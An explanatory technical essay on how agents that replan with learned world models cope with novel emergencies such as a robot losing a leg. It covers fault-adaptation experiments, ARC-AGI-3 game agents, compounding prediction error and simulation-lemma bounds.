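# Risks of agents replanning with self-built world models in novel emergencies

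## World models, replanning and what makes an emergency new

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. An agent (a robot or program that acts on its surroundings) can use such a model as a simulator to try out actions before taking them in reality. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from World Labs, a company that builds such systems.

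An agent's self-built world model is only as good as the experience it learned from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) points out that the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed set of training data. An agent that encounters an event missing from its data has to plan with a model whose predictions about that event have never been corrected. It may have little time, and some mistakes may be irreversible, which raises the question of whether anyone should rely on its choices then.

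For a four-legged robot that inspects pipes and valves in a chemical plant, the state is the complete description of its situation at one moment, including its position, the angle and speed of every joint, the shape of the floor, and the temperature of the pipe beside it. The robot never has direct access to the state, only to observations, which are the partial view its cameras and sensors supply. An action is what the robot does next, such as a set of motor commands, and a policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

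A reward is a number that scores each step, positive for inspecting a valve and negative for falling. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly how many steps ahead count in a decision. It is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 1,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.999.

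Here, a world model estimates how an agent's actions change the world. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$, which the model approximates as $\hat{P}(s'|s,a)$. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, but planning depends on the dynamics. Many current systems predict a compressed representation of the scene instead of every pixel. Either way, the agent can feed each prediction back into the model to get the next one, producing a sequence of predicted states called a rollout.

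### Two uses of the model

One use of a world model is replanning. At each step the agent estimates its current state, proposes several candidate action sequences, runs a rollout for each and scores the results. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, discards the rest, takes a new observation and starts again. Control engineers have long done the same with hand-written equations, and call it model predictive control. Zhu explains that the constant feedback limits the damage from prediction errors and outside disturbances.

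When an agent replans, a new observation corrects its estimate of where it is, but does not by itself correct its model's prediction of how motor commands move the body. A robot with a damaged leg can therefore replan ten times a second and make the same mistake each time.

The other use is training in imagination, in which the agent improves its policy on rollouts instead of on real experience. Because the planning is done during training, the agent can then act at once without searching. In a prominent example, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set their agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes an experienced human about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent had to learn this offline, from recordings alone.

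Training had three phases. First, the world model learned to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, at 20 frames a second, labelled with the players' actions. The researchers then extended it to predict which action a player would take in a given task, which gave them a policy that imitated the players, and whether the task had succeeded, which gave them a learned reward. Finally, they froze the world model and let the policy practise inside it, starting each rollout from a moment in the recordings. Reinforcement learning made actions more likely when they led to better results than expected, while a penalty kept the policy close to the version that imitated players.

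The agent played the real game only after that. In 1,000 hour-long episodes, it obtained diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, a late step towards diamonds, in 29%. The team also fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the same players, and that agent made the pickaxe in 11%. An earlier Dreamer had found diamonds, but it learned through live play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent found them within 100 million steps in the game itself. The offline result is therefore good evidence that practice in a learned model can improve behaviour in the real environment, though the success rate at the hardest step was low.

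Dreamer 4's discount factor was 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. Getting a diamond took much longer, and a fixed sequence of prompts helped the agent do it by leading it through intermediate tasks.

A side experiment bears more directly on unfamiliar situations. Minecraft has an ordinary landscape, the Overworld, and an underworld of lava and red rock, the Nether. When Hafner and colleagues trained the model only on the Overworld, it generated poor video from starting frames in the Nether. They also trained a version on video of the Nether and a third region, the End, but without the players' actions. On two measures of image accuracy, its predictions of what actions would do in those regions scored 76% and 80% as high as those of a model trained with all the actions. So a model can apply what it has learned about actions to another place,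 provided its training included video of that place.

Dreamer 4 generated all its imagined experience before the test. An agent that retrained itself during an emergency would first have to update its model and then repeat the last phase, and researchers have measured how long this kind of adaptation takes. In both uses, the agent commonly optimises as though its model were correct, which control theorists call certainty equivalence. Errors in the model then affect which actions the agent chooses, and a search for the best-scoring plan can even favour plans that score well because of those errors (model exploitation).

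A self-built world model differs from the simulators that engineers have used for decades. People wrote the equations and measured the constants in an engineer's simulator, so they can look up what it leaves out. A digital twin is a simulator of one particular object, such as a single pump, that its operators keep matched to the object using sensor readings. Some systems are mixed cases, such as the one described in World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), which turns real robots and surroundings into simulations for training and testing. Any of these can be wrong about a robot's broken leg. But a self-built model consists of numerical weights that training has fitted to data. It has no list of assumptions to inspect, and the agent may keep changing the weights while it works.

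### What competence proves about the model

Many agents have no separate world model, only a policy that turns observations into actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that such an agent must still contain a predictive model if it is competent at a rich enough family of goals. The conditions of the proof matter because the result could be taken as a reason for confidence in capable agents.

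Goals in the theorem are chains of sub-goals, and an agent may have a choice between chains. A maintenance robot, for example, can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The agent counts as competent if, on every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then reconstruct the transition probabilities with an error of at most

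$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that turning a stiff valve succeeds 70% of the time. Before making 100 attempts, the agent must commit to one of two goals: the valve turns at most $k$ times, or it turns more than $k$ times. As $k$ rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first near 70, and the switching point reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

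The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.105 for a transition that happens half the time. For one that happens one time in a hundred, it is at most 0.021, which is twice the true probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn some low-probability transitions. Equipment failures are often low-probability transitions.

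Later results relax other conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and choose partly at random. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required good performance only on average over a set of test goals. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), if an agent is competent only with a limited set of actions, its policy encodes only a partial model covering those actions.

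*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi's plain-language account of these results from November 2026, states their limits. A thermostat controls temperature well with a simple switching rule and needs no model, because its goals never extend more than one step ahead. More generally, no theorem of this type can prove that an agent must preserve distinctions that its goals never test. If none of the inspection robot's tasks involved walking on three legs, its excellent record on four is no evidence that it can predict what will happen when it walks on three.

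Richens and colleagues also assume that transition probabilities never change and that some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other. These assumptions fit emergencies poorly. If a robot breaks a leg, for example, one of them fails. If the state leaves out the leg's condition, the break changes the transition probabilities. If the state includes it, the probabilities can stay fixed, but none of the robot's actions can restore the leg. Cifuentes keeps both assumptions, and so does Nayebi in the theorem on recovering transition probabilities.

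An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), does deal with changed environments. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model, one that captures which variables influence which and so what happens when something interferes with them. The proof covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, which excludes most of what a robot does. Together, the 2024 and 2025 theorems imply that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can therefore pass every test of the 2025 kind and still lack the knowledge it needs when its body changes.

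### Novel emergencies

A novel emergency is a situation outside the agent's training experience in which delay is harmful and some mistakes cannot be undone. The problem is easier if any of these conditions is missing. The agent can rehearse for a familiar emergency, experiment or wait for help when there is time, and learn by trial and error when every mistake is reversible.

Whether a situation is new depends on the agent. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the US defence research agency DARPA defined novelty in its SAIL-ON programme as a violation of the implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. *NovelGym* (2024) gives the example of a mirror-reversed floor plan, which is new to an agent that assumes a fixed layout but perhaps not to one that measures distances with a laser scanner. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) uses the term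 "imperceptible novelty" for cases where the world is unlike anything the agent has experienced but the agent's observations are still familiar.

In an emergency, what has changed matters as much as how unfamiliar the change is. We can write the model as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \theta)$, where $f$ is the form of the prediction rule and $\theta$ stands for adjustable quantities such as weights and motor strengths. This lets us distinguish three kinds of novelty.

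When a parameter changes, $f$ still fits and only $\theta$ is wrong. For example, a worn motor might deliver 70% of its former torque. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) mentions the everyday case of an object that weighs less than a robot expects.

When the structure changes, $f$ itself no longer fits. A robot that has lost a leg tips over in postures that used to be stable. Setting the missing leg's motor torque to zero does not repair the model, because it would still include the leg's weight and a foot that touches the ground. Some commands can still be issued but no longer have their original effects. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) classes this as a change to actions, as distinct from a change to objects.

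The remaining kind is a hazard for which the model's state $s$ has no variable. Suppose solvent vapour has leaked into the plant, and the robot's model covers joints, footholds and obstacles but not gas. Its predictions about walking stay correct until a hot motor ignites the vapour. Adjusting $\theta$ does not help, because $s$ still has no variable for gas. Richens and Everitt note that changes to the set of variables do not fit naturally into their framework either.

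The borders depend on how the model represents the world. If a robot's model already includes the number of working legs as a parameter, losing a leg counts as a parameter change.

### The inspection robot and the rover

Suppose the robot is crossing a raised steel walkway when a hind leg fails. At first it can't tell whether a motor has died or the leg has snapped. It can try to limp to the stairs, lie down where it is or call the control room. A fall could break a pipe below, and that couldn't be undone. Lying down is usually safer, but the robot might block an escape route or come to rest beside a leak. Still, an operator can take over within a minute or so, and a person can carry the robot away.

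A planetary rover with a failing wheel on a sliding slope cannot get timely help from people. Radio signals may take many minutes in each direction, and nobody will come to repair it. It must act on its own model or on a response its designers fixed in advance.

In both cases, trusting the agent means having good reason to believe, before the event, that its choices will turn out better than the available alternatives. Its model does not have to be accurate in every respect, since a model with large errors can still rank the best plan first. However, even a model that is right about almost everything can be wrong about the one step that matters. If lying down on the walkway leads to serious harm one time in fifty, a replanned descent on three legs has to cause it less often, and someone needs evidence that it does. On the slope, where staying put may mean certain loss, a plan with an even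 chance of success would be worth following.

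## How agents adapt to a changed world, and how fast

Designers can prepare an agent for change by making it robust in advance or by letting it adapt during use. They can make it robust, for instance, by training it on many floor surfaces and payloads until one fixed policy copes with all of them. An agent that adapts during use updates its model or policy after the change, based on what it then observes. Control engineers similarly distinguish passive fault tolerance, which relies on margins for expected faults, from active fault tolerance, which monitors a system and reconfigures its controller while it runs. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, point out that these classical methods are robust and need little data. But engineers must write the equations for each system by hand, which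 restricts the methods to fairly simple systems.

A learned model might remove that restriction, because the agent can refit it from new data. Roboticists have worked on this for two decades, and *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) traces the work to two papers. In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson published a method for a robot to revise its model of its own body after losing a part. In 2015, Cully and colleagues had a robot compute a library of behaviours beforehand, so that after damage it needed only a few trials to find one that worked. Most systems since then combine the two approaches, and how much they prepare beforehand largely determines how fast they adapt.

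### Retraining after a fault

Domberg and Schildbach's system leaves nearly everything until after the fault. It uses DreamerV3, the earlier Dreamer that learned Minecraft through live play. They train the agent until its performance levels off and then put it to work. As it works, its world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps. Once those steps have passed, the system compares each prediction $\hat{x}$ with the measured value $x$ and averages the gap:

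$$e_t = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

The system averages again over every measured quantity, such as joint angles and speeds, to get one prediction residual for observations. The same calculation for rewards gives a second residual. Both stay nearly constant as long as nothing changes. The system tracks a running mean and standard deviation for each, and treats any value more than three standard deviations from the mean as a change.

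The system then starts training again without human intervention. The robot keeps moving under its old policy while the system collects new data and refits the world model to them. It excludes data recorded before the change because they may no longer match the robot's body. The policy trains on rollouts from the refitted model, and as it improves, the robot gathers more useful data. Training stops when the residuals, the reward and several internal training measures have all settled. The system checks several measures, since a policy can look fully trained only because its world model does not yet represent the harder situations.

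In their first test, Domberg and Schildbach halved the gear ratio of one randomly chosen joint in a simulated two-dimensional walker, and the walker began to lose its balance. Within 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, most measures were returning toward their old values, although the walker still tripped occasionally.

The second test comes closest to the inspection robot on the walkway. It used a simulation of ANYmal, a four-legged robot used in industry and research. After 25 million steps of ordinary training, the researchers cut the speed of the three motors in its right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped repeatedly and sometimes fell. Its gait became stable after an average of 5,000 steps, or about four minutes. In the slowest of the nine runs averaged, training continued until 17,000 steps after the fault, or roughly 14 minutes at the same rate. Domberg and Schildbach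 also plot a failed run, in which the measures never settled and the system aborted the adaptation. If these were all the runs, one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to over 40%.

For their last test, Domberg and Schildbach moved an agent from a simulator to a real one-tenth-scale model car, where it made 20 decisions a second and had to adapt to the differences between simulation and reality. At first the car drove jerkily, strayed too close to the walls and crashed. The agent took about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, to drive stably, and about 40,000 steps, or 33 minutes, to earn as much reward as it had in simulation. Adapting to a later change in the tyres' grip took only about 10,000 steps. Domberg and Schildbach infer that adaptation time grows with the size of the change, and see no fundamental reason why the method could not handle any change, given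 enough time. These are broad conclusions to draw from a few cases, and an emergency may not allow enough time to adapt.

The faults in the walker and ANYmal also only changed parameters. Neither robot lost a leg or met a hazard for which its model had no variable. Both robots learned by making mistakes. Domberg and Schildbach acknowledge that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it learns to avoid it, and call the resulting unpredictable behaviour "most often a dealbreaker" in real deployments. Unlike a model car that can hit a wall and carry on, a heavy robot above a chemical pipe may not get a second try.

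### Learning about damage before it happens

An agent can adapt much faster if it has already learned about similar damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) shows this with LEAP, a method for a soft robotic wrist. Six flexible plastic lattices move the wrist, and a learned model estimates the forces on the wrist from how it bends. The researchers recorded more than six hours of data from individual lattices, including over four hours from lattices they had cut or burned. They used the data to train a network that predicts forces for a given state of damage, then picked 30 representative states.

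After new damage, LEAP leaves the network alone and looks for the weighted sum of its 30 predictions that best matches the measured forces:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{30} a_i\, W(p, z_i)$$

Here $W(p, z_i)$ is the predicted force for pose $p$ if the damage were state $z_i$. Only the weights $a_i$ change, and they can be found by ordinary least squares. For a single lattice, this took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and cut the average error by 87%. For the whole wrist, it took 60 seconds of data collection and 4.5 seconds of computing on a laptop.

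The researchers then mounted the wrist on a robot arm, which had to follow a curved surface by touch alone. With an intact wrist, the arm stayed in contact for 85% of the path. When they burned one lattice and cut another, the arm lost contact before the end of the path. After adaptation, contact returned to 85%, averaged over three trials.

Much of this speed comes from the material. Damage in one part of a lattice barely alters the effect of damage elsewhere, so the effects roughly add up, and a weighted sum can represent combinations missing from the network's training data. Avtges and colleagues present this as an advantage over rigid mechanisms, which include most robot legs. LEAP also needs a force sensor or an object of known weight as a reference for fitting its weights. The wrist was passive in the tracing test, where LEAP had to relearn how to interpret the wrist's bending while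 the rule that moved the arm stayed the same.

Pokhrel, Datar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling*, try to do without new data altogether. They argue that driving a damaged vehicle in order to collect data is itself dangerous, because the vehicle has to move under a model that is known to be wrong, and the driving can make the damage worse. Their model, ZLIK, takes a description in words, such as "broken axle", along with the last two seconds of motion, and predicts the next half-second. They trained it in a simulator on healthy vehicles and on vehicles with five kinds of damage. For comparison they took ANYCAR, an adaptive model trained on healthy vehicles, and gave it different amounts of data from after the damage. These are the average squared prediction errors for two kinds of damage:

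| Model | Dropped from a height | Broken axle |
|---|---|---|
| ANYCAR, no new data | 5.24 | 2.02 |
| ANYCAR, 20 seconds of new data | 5.20 | 2.51 |
| ANYCAR, 5 minutes | 3.15 | 1.89 |
| ANYCAR, 10 minutes | 2.76 | 1.73 |
| Plain model of a healthy vehicle, no new data | 3.85 | 0.97 |
| ZLIK, no new data | 1.52 | 0.26 |

Twenty seconds of data barely improved predictions after a fall and made them worse with a broken axle. Refitting a large model in the first moments of an emergency may therefore help little, or even make its predictions worse.

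The table gives weaker evidence that the verbal descriptions help. With a broken axle, even the plain model, which had no information about damage, beat ANYCAR after ten minutes of new data, so part of ZLIK's lead must come from something other than the descriptions. When Pokhrel and colleagues gave ZLIK a false description of a vehicle with a broken axle, calling it undamaged, the error rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. For vehicles that had fallen, false descriptions raised it from 0.31 to between 0.37 and 0.39. ZLIK probably does well because it was trained on damaged vehicles and can recognise much of the damage from two seconds of motion. It also depends on a diagnosis, which the simulator provides by reporting broken parts. A real vehicle would need a separate monitoring system, which might be unable to describe what has happened in a novel emergency.

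Kim's own experiment measures the downside of searching for a better behaviour. A simulated six-legged robot loses a leg, loses the lower part of a leg, or has a leg's joints lock. Before the damage, the system has learned how well different gaits hold up on damaged bodies over repeated use. It knows which leg has failed and how, and can choose from 24 gaits. It picks one using a deliberately cautious estimate, tries it for 0.75 seconds, and continues for another 0.75 seconds if the gait looks viable. Then it updates its estimates and walks with the best gait so far for 0.75 seconds before the next trial. After at most ten trials, or 22.5 seconds, it commits to one gait. Nobody sets the robot upright between trials, so a stumble in one affects the next.

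Kim scores walking from 0 to 1 by speed, straightness, energy use and stability, relative to an undamaged robot. Over 108 tasks, the gait the robot finally chose scored 0.086 higher than the old gait, and the share of tasks that ended in very poor walking fell by 17.6 percentage points. The average score over the whole recovery, including trials, rose by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.017 to 0.035), so there may have been no gain in that average.

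The locked joints explain much of this. With a locked leg, the old gait still scored 0.418, compared with about 0.10 after an amputation or a fracture, so the robot had more to lose by trying alternatives. Its average score over the recovery fell by 0.035, though that interval also includes zero, while its final gait scored 0.098 higher. When the robot had lost all or part of a leg, it risked little by searching, but it also walked badly afterwards.

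### Agents that learn the rules of new games

Software agents have made much larger gains in the past year, in worlds where they start with no model of the rules. The main test is a set of video games called ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game appears as a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the agent gets no instructions. It has to find out what its actions do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

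The score depends on how few actions the agent needs to finish each level. If a fairly typical successful human takes $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap. An agent that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

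When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best AI model scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used a harness (the software that connects a model to a game) that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns. With a simpler harness that preserved only the model's own notes, its best score was 62.7%. With the fuller harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *Results*, updated to November 20, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed a special setup for its perfect score.

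Agents can adapt without retraining. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a freely available language model, one graphics card and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The system doesn't train any network weights on the test games, so what an agent learns about a game is in text and code that a person could read.

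*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this furthest. Its agent writes its world model as a program, checks the program against every move so far, and uses it to search for a plan. It then carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it drops the rest of the plan and reconsiders. With Claude Fable 5 as the underlying model, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, against 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding harness. The foundation warns that the public games are easier than the private ones and that results on them are not a valid measure of progress towards general intelligence. Those results can still show which parts of Schema matter.

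Zeng and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time and ran each version on the ten hardest public games with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 59.2% without planning inside the program and 52.4%, the largest drop, without the check after each action. In one game, the unchecked agent assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. An agent that replans in an emergency could likewise keep following a plan after its model's predictions have proved wrong.

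Schema treats old data in the opposite way to Domberg and Schildbach's system, testing every revision against the whole history. In one game, a version without this test made a change that improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the history from 97.7% to 65.2%. The rules of these games are unknown but stay the same, so old observations remain valid. When a robot's leg breaks, the agent has to work out which old observations no longer hold and which, such as the position of the stairs, are still valid.

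A game of this kind differs from an emergency in other ways too. The game doesn't change while the agent thinks, and some games have an undo action. The agent knows from the start that it is somewhere new, and has no well-practised habits that have suddenly become wrong. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The scores still matter, because an agent in an emergency needs to learn a new world from few actions. The foundation chose to count actions partly because taking fewer of them means less exposure to hazards. The scores are evidence that AI can learn this way to some extent, but they don't show how well an agent does when the world keeps changing and one wrong experiment can cause permanent failure.

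### Is it safer not to adapt?

Adapting in an emergency is risky, but so is keeping a policy trained for a world that has since changed. If that policy is going to fail anyway, an agent that learns at least has a chance to recover.

The old policy often fails, but an agent cannot assume that the policy is useless just because its predictions have gone wrong. ANYmal fell, the model car crashed, and the robot arm lost the surface it was tracing. Kim's robot, though, could still walk with locked joints, and some of Domberg and Schildbach's walkers were almost unaffected by the fault.

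Learning usually helped in these experiments, except in ANYmal's failed run and for the vehicle model that got worse after 20 seconds of new data. But nearly all the successes involved kinds of faults that the designers had chosen in advance, and LEAP, ZLIK and Kim's system had trained on similar damage. The results are therefore good evidence for preparing agents for damage, but weaker evidence about how agents would adapt to damage that nobody anticipated.

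The agent also has to get through the learning period. Suppose a task lasts $H$ minutes, learning takes the first $T$ of them, and $q$ measures how well the agent does per minute. Adapting then beats keeping the old policy only if

$$(H-T)(q_{\text{new}}-q_{\text{old}}) > T(q_{\text{old}}-q_{\text{learning}})$$

The left side is the gain after learning, and the right side is the loss during it. Domberg and Schildbach's agents start from the old policy, so they probably lose little at first. Kim's robot tries out other gaits and can lose more, as it seems to have done with locked joints. In either case, a robot that needs two minutes to reach the stairs gains little from a method that takes four minutes to steady its gait. The formula also overstates the value of adapting, because it lets good work later make up for any mistake, even one the robot can't repair, such as a burst pipe.

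The argument is weakest where it assumes the robot must either keep its old policy or learn a new one. The inspection robot can also lie down, and an operator can take over within about a minute. If it learned at ANYmal's pace, it would still be stumbling above the pipes three minutes after an operator could have taken over. Domberg and Schildbach suggest that a damaged inspection robot should adapt only enough to reach a safe place and wait for a mechanic, since further experiments could worsen the damage or endanger the equipment around it. They think a stuck planetary rover with no help coming has to keep adapting, even if doing so has serious downsides. A rover on a sliding slope may have just seconds, though, and the only methods here that adapted in under a minute relied on earlier training with similar damage.

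## How small model errors grow over a plan

Even an agent that has adapted well to a change will have a slightly wrong model. One-step error is the difference between the next state the model predicts from the true current state and the state that actually follows. Training usually minimises this error, and it can be very small. But a plan covers many steps, and in a rollout every prediction after the first starts from the previous prediction. Compounding error is the growth of prediction error as the rollout gets longer.

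Part of this growth occurs because physical systems can amplify small differences. If a model overestimates a robot's lean by one degree, it will then predict that the robot falls too soon, even if it makes no new errors. The rest occurs because the model has to make predictions from states that were not in its training data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes how small mistakes in speed, geometry or contact timing can push a rollout away from the training data, and eventually into physically impossible states. Outside the training data, the model's one-step errors may be much larger than any its designers measured.

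Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured this drift in a small model of a chaotic system. They compared the model's internal state during a rollout with the state it would have had after seeing the real data. After 39 steps, the gap was 39% of the typical distance between two unrelated states. By the end of the 200-step test, it was about equal to that distance. Chaos explains little of the early failure, because small errors in this system take about 233 steps on average to grow by a factor of 2.7. When they also trained the model to reconstruct the real data from its own rollouts, its predictions stayed usable for about 70 steps instead of 39.

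### Errors near instability

Suppose a robot starts with a tilt of 1 degree, which grows by 10% at each step if the robot does nothing. Its model predicts 12% growth, so its one-step error is under 2%. After 20 steps, the true tilt is 6.7 degrees and the predicted tilt is 9.6 degrees, which is 43% too high.

Now suppose the robot is standing firmly, so that its tilt shrinks to 0.90 of its previous value at each step, and its model uses 0.92. The model's factor is again off by 0.02, but the gap between the predicted and true tilt never exceeds 0.09 degrees and shrinks toward zero as both tilts do.

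More generally, suppose each step adds a new error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $k$ steps the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

With $L = 0.9$, the total never exceeds $10\varepsilon$, however long the plan is. With $L = 1.1$, it can reach $57\varepsilon$ after 20 steps and about $138{,}000\,\varepsilon$ after 100. At $L = 1$, the formula on the right does not apply, and the sum is $k\varepsilon$.

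Errors are especially dangerous when they put the model on the wrong side of $L = 1$. If the true factor is 1.01 and the model uses 0.99, the model predicts that a robot's 1-degree tilt will shrink to 0.37 degrees over 100 steps. The tilt actually grows to 2.7 degrees as the robot slowly topples over.

Emergencies often bring a system close to this boundary. A four-legged robot that normally recovers its balance after a nudge may not recover if it loses the use of a leg. A rover's wheels may hold on a slope until the ground begins to slide. Damage can change $L$ itself, so a model's errors may grow where they used to fade, even if its one-step error is no larger than before.

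### A worst-case limit on the error

To choose a plan, an agent needs to estimate the plan's value, which is the total discounted reward it will bring. The simulation lemma, introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002, bounds the error in that estimate. Lobel and Parr proved the tightest possible version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model predicts rewards correctly. Let $\delta$ be the largest one-step error in total variation, which is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. For any policy, the true value $V$ and the model's estimate $\hat V$ then satisfy

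$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\delta))}$$

The proof measures how much the model's predictions overlap with reality. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. With $\delta = 0.01$, this minimum is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The error in the expected reward at step $t$ is at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$, and adding up these errors with the usual discounting gives the bound.

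The table shows how much error the bound allows when $\delta = 0.01$. The largest possible value equals the effective horizon, because the agent can earn a reward of at most 1 per step.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Largest error in value | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.997 (as in Dreamer 4) | 333 | 256 | 77% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

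The original lemma was looser. At a discount factor of 0.99, it allowed an error of 99 out of a possible 100, and raising $\delta$ to 0.02 increased the allowed error to 198, which exceeds the maximum. Lobel and Parr explain that the lemma kept adding misplaced probability at every step, even after all of the probability had been misplaced.

The bound cannot be improved, because a simple example reaches it. In one world, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In another, the agent has a chance $\delta$ at each step of falling from that state into a trap, which gives no reward and has no exit. The lemma treats the model and reality symmetrically, so the trap can exist in reality and be missing from the model. An inspection robot would face this if each step along a walkway carried a 1% chance of a fatal fall that its model left out. An irreversible accident that the model does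 not predict can therefore produce the largest error the bound allows.

If the agent picks the policy that scores highest in its model, its loss compared with the truly best policy can be up to twice the bound. At a discount factor of 0.99, this maximum is 99.5 out of 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

Real models usually do better than this, since few are equally wrong everywhere and always in the most harmful direction. Total variation can also be too strict. If a deterministic model of a deterministic world predicts a position that is one millimetre off, total variation counts the prediction as entirely wrong.

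In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead used the distance between predicted and real next states. They bound the error in value by the discounted sum of these distances along the real path, multiplied by a constant $K$ that measures how sharply the estimated value changes between nearby states. A centimetre makes little difference on open floor, but at the edge of a walkway it may determine whether the robot falls, so $K$ can be very large where accuracy matters most.

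Neither bound is easy to apply to a novel emergency, because nobody can measure a model's largest error over states nobody has seen. For large video models, the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) found no analysis that bounds how fast drift can grow for a given architecture, and reported that researchers do not measure drift in a standard way.

### Long rollouts in large models

Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRoamBench*, tested 12 large world models that generate video in response to keyboard commands such as walking forward or turning left. They scored rollouts of different lengths. These are the average scores out of 100 for scenes in first-person view:

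| | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Visual quality | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Memory of places | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Overall | 63.2 | 59.8 | 54.0 |

To test memory, the researchers moved the viewer out and back, reconstructed the scene in 3D from the outbound and return parts of the video, and compared the reconstructions. Memory declined much faster than the ability to follow commands. If a robot used such a model to plan its way off the walkway, the model might respond correctly to every imagined turn while the stairs changed shape or disappeared. Strong memory in short rollouts did not predict a slower decline (rank correlation 0.06).

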